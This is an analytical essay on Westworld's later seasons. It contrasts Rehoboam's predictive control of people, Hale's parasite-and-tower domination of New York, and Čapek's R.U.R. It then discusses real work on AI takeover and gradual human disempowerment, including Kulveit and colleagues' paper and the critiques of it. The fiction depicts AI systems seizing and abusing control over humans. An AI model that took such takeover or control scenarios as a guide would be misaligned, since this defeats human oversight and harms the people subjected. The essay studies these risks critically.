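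But nobody offered Rehoboam's subjects a bargain. Rice Media's article gives the example of Singapore's schools, which used to sort pupils into streams by ability. It argues that a low stream could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, much as Caleb's file did. Parents knew about streaming, though, and an education minister eventually dismantled it. No one could reform Rehoboam that way, because hardly anyone knew what it did.

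Nussbaum finds the season's politics thin because they offer only a choice between safety and freedom, borrowed from the ending of *Deus Ex*, a video game from 2000. For instance, nobody suggests that Caleb could open the freezers, publish the forecasts and keep the machine running to warn of famines. Primetimer's *Westworld hasn't been able to fix its villain problem* quotes David Sims, who thinks surveillance is a worthy and timely subject but says that "big data simply doesn't make for a compelling onscreen villain". Perhaps the show needed Serac to give the database a human face.

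### The earpiece

For most of the season Serac appears to be in charge. He boasts that history finally has an author, and he seems to mean himself. In the finale Maeve learns about his earpiece, and he admits that Rehoboam guides him. The A.V. Club's *Westworld offers a shallow hope for the future* calls the twist "neat" but complains that the show does nothing interesting with it.

Serac's repetition of Rehoboam's lines ruins the fourth premise. A person who is supposed to keep a machine in check needs an independent way of judging it, and Serac gets both his forecasts and his words from Rehoboam. He did build Rehoboam and give it its purpose, so in one sense he was steering it all along. He may also have chosen to repeat its lines because they worked better than his own. The show doesn't reveal when he started doing this or whether he ever refused a line. His good intentions could be real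 and still make no difference to what happened.

Dolores's side has a similar weakness. Caleb carries a strategy that Solomon wrote, and a virtual assistant directs him through the riots towards Incite. The A.V. Club describes his great choice as doing what a friendly robot told him to do. Maeve insists that Dolores picked him for his ability to choose, and he does give the final order himself, after hearing Serac's case against it.

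A real dispute in November 2026 raised a similar question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people at the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. They reasoned that once AI could demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical. Critics saw a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted this. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it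 complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its reporting. The argument Mills describes is stronger than Serac's in one respect, since it would give AI control only after it had demonstrated this ability. Amodei's distinction would rule out Rehoboam, but it might be hard to apply in time, because Rehoboam governs largely by completing tasks such as matching people to jobs.

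## Humans under the control of hosts

Rehoboam controls people through their prospects, but in season four Hale controls their brains, so she doesn't need to forecast what they will do. She hates humans and, unlike Serac, doesn't claim to be saving them. She wants a world that hosts can enjoy until they are ready to leave their bodies behind.

### How Hale takes over

Hale's host copies of senior officials give her the government, but she can't rule the public that way. For the public she uses flies.

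She uses the flies to spread the parasite through her Roaring Twenties park. The flies crawl into visitors' bodies, and the visitors take the infection home. She calls this the "superspreader event of the century", a line that Perry (2022), in *Westworld season 4, episode 4 recap*, found jarring. Joy told TheWrap that the writers had adapted a real parasite, which flies pick up from grass and pass to cows or people. Joy said that a park with guests from all over the world was the ideal place to start a plague.

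A transmitter sends Hale's commands as tones that humans can't hear, but the commands work badly on adults. According to Westworld Wiki's *Generation Loss*, Hale explains that adult brains are too rigid and always resist somewhat, whereas in children the parasite and the mind grow up together. She had to wait about a generation for those children to become adults, which Joy thought was still very fast for a political takeover. Christina's roommate, Maya, seems to be one of them. She has nightmares about a childhood picnic where flies swarmed over her parents and then over her.

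Hale also builds a much larger version of the park's transmitter, a white tower in New York harbour where the Statue of Liberty used to stand. Only hosts and outliers can see it, according to TV Insider's *‘Westworld’: The Host in Black Questions the Nature of His Reality*.

The tower can make millions of people do anything, and the storylines Christina writes at Olympiad determine what they do all day, though she doesn't know it. Hale wants humans busy enough that they never question their reality, according to The Independent's *Westworld season 4 episode 5 recap*. The Escapist compares Christina to Lee Sizemore, the head writer who composed the hosts' storylines in the original park.

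### Options, scripts and commands

By this point the series has shown three ways of steering people, and they leave different amounts of room for resistance.

Rehoboam restricts people's options. When the machine recruiter turns Caleb down, Rehoboam hasn't altered his wish for the job or his anger at the rejection. He can still turn to crime, help a stranger and join a revolution. He mainly lacks information, which is why Dolores could start an uprising by sending people the files Rehoboam kept on them.

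Christina scripts whole lives. She finds that one of her old storylines matches what happened to Peter, the man who phoned her and then jumped to his death. Peter noticed the pattern and worked out who was behind it, but he apparently still met the end she had written. He was right to contact her, though, because Christina has the stories erased once she understands what they do.

The A.V. Club's *Westworld peeks behind the curtain of its gamified reality* compares Christina's situation to *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. The comparison fits the people she writes about less well, because Truman makes his own decisions, even though his producers control his surroundings and hire everyone he meets. He is closer to Caleb under Rehoboam than to Peter.

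The tower issues direct commands, which Hale demonstrates to a host copy of Caleb on a crowded street. When she raises one finger, hundreds of people stop, and when she lowers it, they carry on as if nothing had happened. People who don't notice the interruption have no reason to resent it, so resistance depends on a body in which the parasite fails or on an attack on the equipment. The original Caleb, infected as an adult, aims a gun at Maeve on Hale's orders but shoots William's replica instead. Earlier, Maeve turns off her own hearing and runs the park's transmitter at full power. The noise knocks down the replica and frees Caleb long enough to take Hale prisoner.

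These methods overlap in Hale's city, where Christina can also freeze her boss by shouting "stop". But Rehoboam's control is easier to hide, because someone could live under it for a whole lifetime and blame bad luck for how things turned out. Direct command needs a tower so big that Hale has to stop people from seeing it.

### The park turned inside out

Joy described the twist to TheWrap as turning New York into a park where humans suffer what hosts used to suffer. Most features of the old park have a counterpart there:

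| In the original park | In Hale's New York |
|---|---|
| Hosts repeat scripted loops | Humans repeat scripted loops |
| Staff freeze hosts with a spoken command | Hale freezes a street with one finger |
| Human guests use hosts for sex and violence | Visiting hosts use humans as entertainment |
| Hosts can't take in evidence of the outside world | Humans can't see the tower |
| Sizemore writes the hosts' stories | Christina writes the humans' stories |

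One important difference from the hosts' earlier treatment is that a human killed by a visiting host stays dead, whereas technicians repaired dead hosts and sent them back to work.

The cruellest example of humans as entertainment comes in the fifth episode, "Zhuangzi". William's replica finds Hale in a street where she has forced a pianist to play until his fingertips bleed. When she decides that there should be dancing, the passers-by dance. Disquiet's *God's Music* reads the scene as a dark callback to the mechanical piano of the first episodes, and jokes that the man's fingers will soon be as bony as the ones in the opening credits. It also connects his music with the tower, since Hale controls people through sound and remarks that humans are "so bound by what they can hear". The reading is convincing because a mechanical piano performs without choosing the tune, much like a host on a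 loop, and Hale has made a man do the same. Unlike the piano, he bleeds and suffers from playing that he can't refuse to do.

Hale doesn't enjoy her control over humans. She shouts "chair!" and three people form a seat for her, then she complains that "God is bored". /Film's *Westworld Season 4, Episode 5 Explores The Nature Of Reality* describes the human chair as one of the most chilling moments in the series.

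### Why Hale's order collapses

Hale never meant the human cities to last. Preston (2022) points out that ruling humans was only a means for Hale to lead the hosts beyond their human nature, which Hale called transcendence. Most of her hosts preferred to stay in the city and play with the humans.

Some humans, called outliers, suddenly become immune to the parasite and stop obeying. They see the tower and realise that their lives have been false. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 4 Episode 5 Review*, Hale makes killing outliers a game for hosts, with transcendence as the prize, whereas Serac usually didn't kill the outliers he dealt with. But hosts who talk to outliers begin to kill themselves days later, according to Gizmodo Australia.

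Hale thinks the outliers are infecting her hosts with something. She rebuilds Caleb hundreds of times, partly because he was the first outlier and she hopes one of the copies will reveal how the infection works. Copy 278 tells her that there is no infection and that the hosts are killing themselves to get away from her. The show doesn't settle the matter, but Caleb's explanation fits William's replica well. When Hale sends the replica to kill an outlier, he can't pull the trigger. When the real William asks him what he thinks of his world, he replies that it isn't his, "it's hers". Hale freed the hosts from human control, but she then decided how all of them should use their freedom.

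The replica's solution is much worse than the problem, because he takes over the tower, overrides Christina's influence and makes people kill one another. Doux Reviews (2022) calls this a game of "survival of the fittest". TVLine's *Westworld Recap* (2022) says the command affects everybody in the city, while Doux Reviews says it reaches infected humans across the world, which fits the global slaughter in the finale better.

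Hale had spent a generation removing people's ability to refuse orders, which kept her safe as long as she was the one giving them. But the tower would transmit commands from anyone who reached its controls, and when someone else told people to kill, hardly anyone could refuse.

### Čapek's robots and Schapker's flies

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", tells of artificial workers who overthrow their makers. Meinecke, in *Review of Westworld, season 4* (2023), finds two strong parallels between the play and the series. Čapek's robots learn too late that they need humans to give them a purpose, and Hale's hosts face the same problem after their victory. Both stories also end with humans and their creations facing extinction. But Meinecke sees Čapek's humans as trapped and helpless, whereas the two sides in *Westworld* are worthy opponents.

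This is true of the leading characters but not of most humans. Nearly everyone who fights back effectively in the later episodes is a host, including Maeve, Bernard and the rebuilt Caleb. Frankie and her small band are the exceptions, and the millions of humans in the city are at least as helpless as anyone in Čapek's play. Both endings combine extinction with a thin hope that something other than humanity will carry on. In the last act of *R.U.R.*, two robots fall in love, and the last surviving human sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. In *Westworld*, the hope lies in Dolores's final simulation.

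Meinecke's main criticism is that the season falls back on liberal humanism instead of seriously challenging the idea of a separate, self-governing individual. Hale loathes her human-like body and wants to transcend it, which could have led to such a challenge. Some posthumanist thinkers, who question whether the human being should be the measure of everything, look to hybrid identities to make it. In the season, Maeve and Caleb draw strength from friendship and from their daughters, and Dolores succeeds by coming to know herself.

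The flies suggest that the writers had something more unusual in mind. Alison Schapker, a showrunner on season four, told Zorrilla in *Westworld showrunner unpacks Season 4's creepiest motif* that people like to imagine they have closed-off boundaries, and that this fiction makes them more vulnerable. Schapker said the pandemic partly inspired the season by showing that humans are not impermeable. Zorrilla reports that Joy and Nolan wanted hosts and humans to struggle over symbiosis and coexistence. Yet the only large-scale symbiosis in the season is parasitic, and Hale gives all the orders. When Caleb disobeys her, he says it is because he has something she lacks. The season presents a hybrid of human and machine only as a horror for human feeling to overcome, which supports Meinecke's criticism.

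Joy offered a more down-to-earth reading in *Cast of dystopian series Westworld takes to heart warning about AI*, a 2022 interview in The Straits Times. Joy told De Souza that social media is an AI, an algorithm that can "hack into our brains" and change people's psychology, especially that of younger children. Joy said the season explores this theme through metaphor.

The metaphor works best for the children, because Maya's generation has never known life without the signal and can't see where it comes from. It also fits that the parasite spreads through a place people visit for fun. But a social media feed only chooses what people see, much as Rehoboam chooses which jobs reach them. It can't make everyone on a street freeze, as the signal can. Jeffrey Wright, who plays Bernard, said in the same interview that people let companies use them as commodities "willingly", whereas nobody in Hale's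 park agreed to be infected by the flies.

### Losing control without a revolt

Hale's resentment and her parasite that makes people obey are weaknesses in the season as an account of how people might really lose control to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence without either, even if no AI revolts or joins others in seeking power.

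Their argument starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people. People can steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more. Around 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to avoid treating all of them too badly.

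If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on using humans will lose out to those that don't. Wages will fall, and the public will have less influence as consumers. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies may come to resemble some oil-rich states, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Culture will also lose a safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading it.

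Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can make each other worse just as easily as they can correct each other. Companies can spend their new wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it as it stops needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare humans, in the extreme case, to cattle on an industrial farm, with no understanding of the systems that feed and house them. Hale's New Yorkers live somewhat like this, but her hosts at least want humans around. If humans lose control gradually, nobody has to want anything from them, and an economy might stop producing what they need simply because they have so little money.

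Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this treats people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as public anger. Jedlička's historical examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which labourers destroyed threshing machines. Opposition to AI already includes hunger strikes and union action by screenwriters. Many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects the outcome to vary between the United States, Europe and China. People therefore look unlikely to slide smoothly into powerlessness without a serious attempt at revolt.

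That is a good objection to the smoothness, but a weaker one to the conclusion. The Luddites revolted and the machines stayed, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such episodes was often brief. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with advanced AI could predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect. A revolt would have the best chance while employers and armies still needed people, but the loss of control would also be hardest to see then.

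*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, disputes the argument on different grounds. Even if nobody earns a wage, some humans will still own the companies and the computers, and governments can tax what AI systems earn. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control, and they would have AI advisers to warn them in time. The post argues that power will probably end up with a small group of humans unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims people didn't intend. Its guess is that either this outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI that is technically under control.

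In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors doubted that good advisers would be enough. The author thought, without being certain, that countries in an arms race might fail to reach a deal even if each had a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The disagreement matters a great deal to the few who might stay in charge, but everybody else might feel little difference between losing power to machines and losing it to the machines' owners.

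Hale's tower is more useful here than her motives. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order, and that automated forces would remove this check. Hale removes it by making humans unable to refuse. William's replica then shows how much depends on who controls the tower, which is closer to the danger of concentrated power described in the post than to a gradual drift. The season also has Jedlička's rebels, but by the time they can do much, there are very few of them and the tower has been running for years.

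Unlike the gradual story, the revolt story also shows how the creators behaved. Humans built the park and wrote the first loops. They also developed the "fidelity" interviews, which test how closely a host copy matches the human it imitates, and Hale now uses them on Caleb. When he looks at her in horror, she tells him that his own kind began these experiments. An AI system would need something like a grudge to imitate her revenge, but anyone who got hold of such tools could use them without one.
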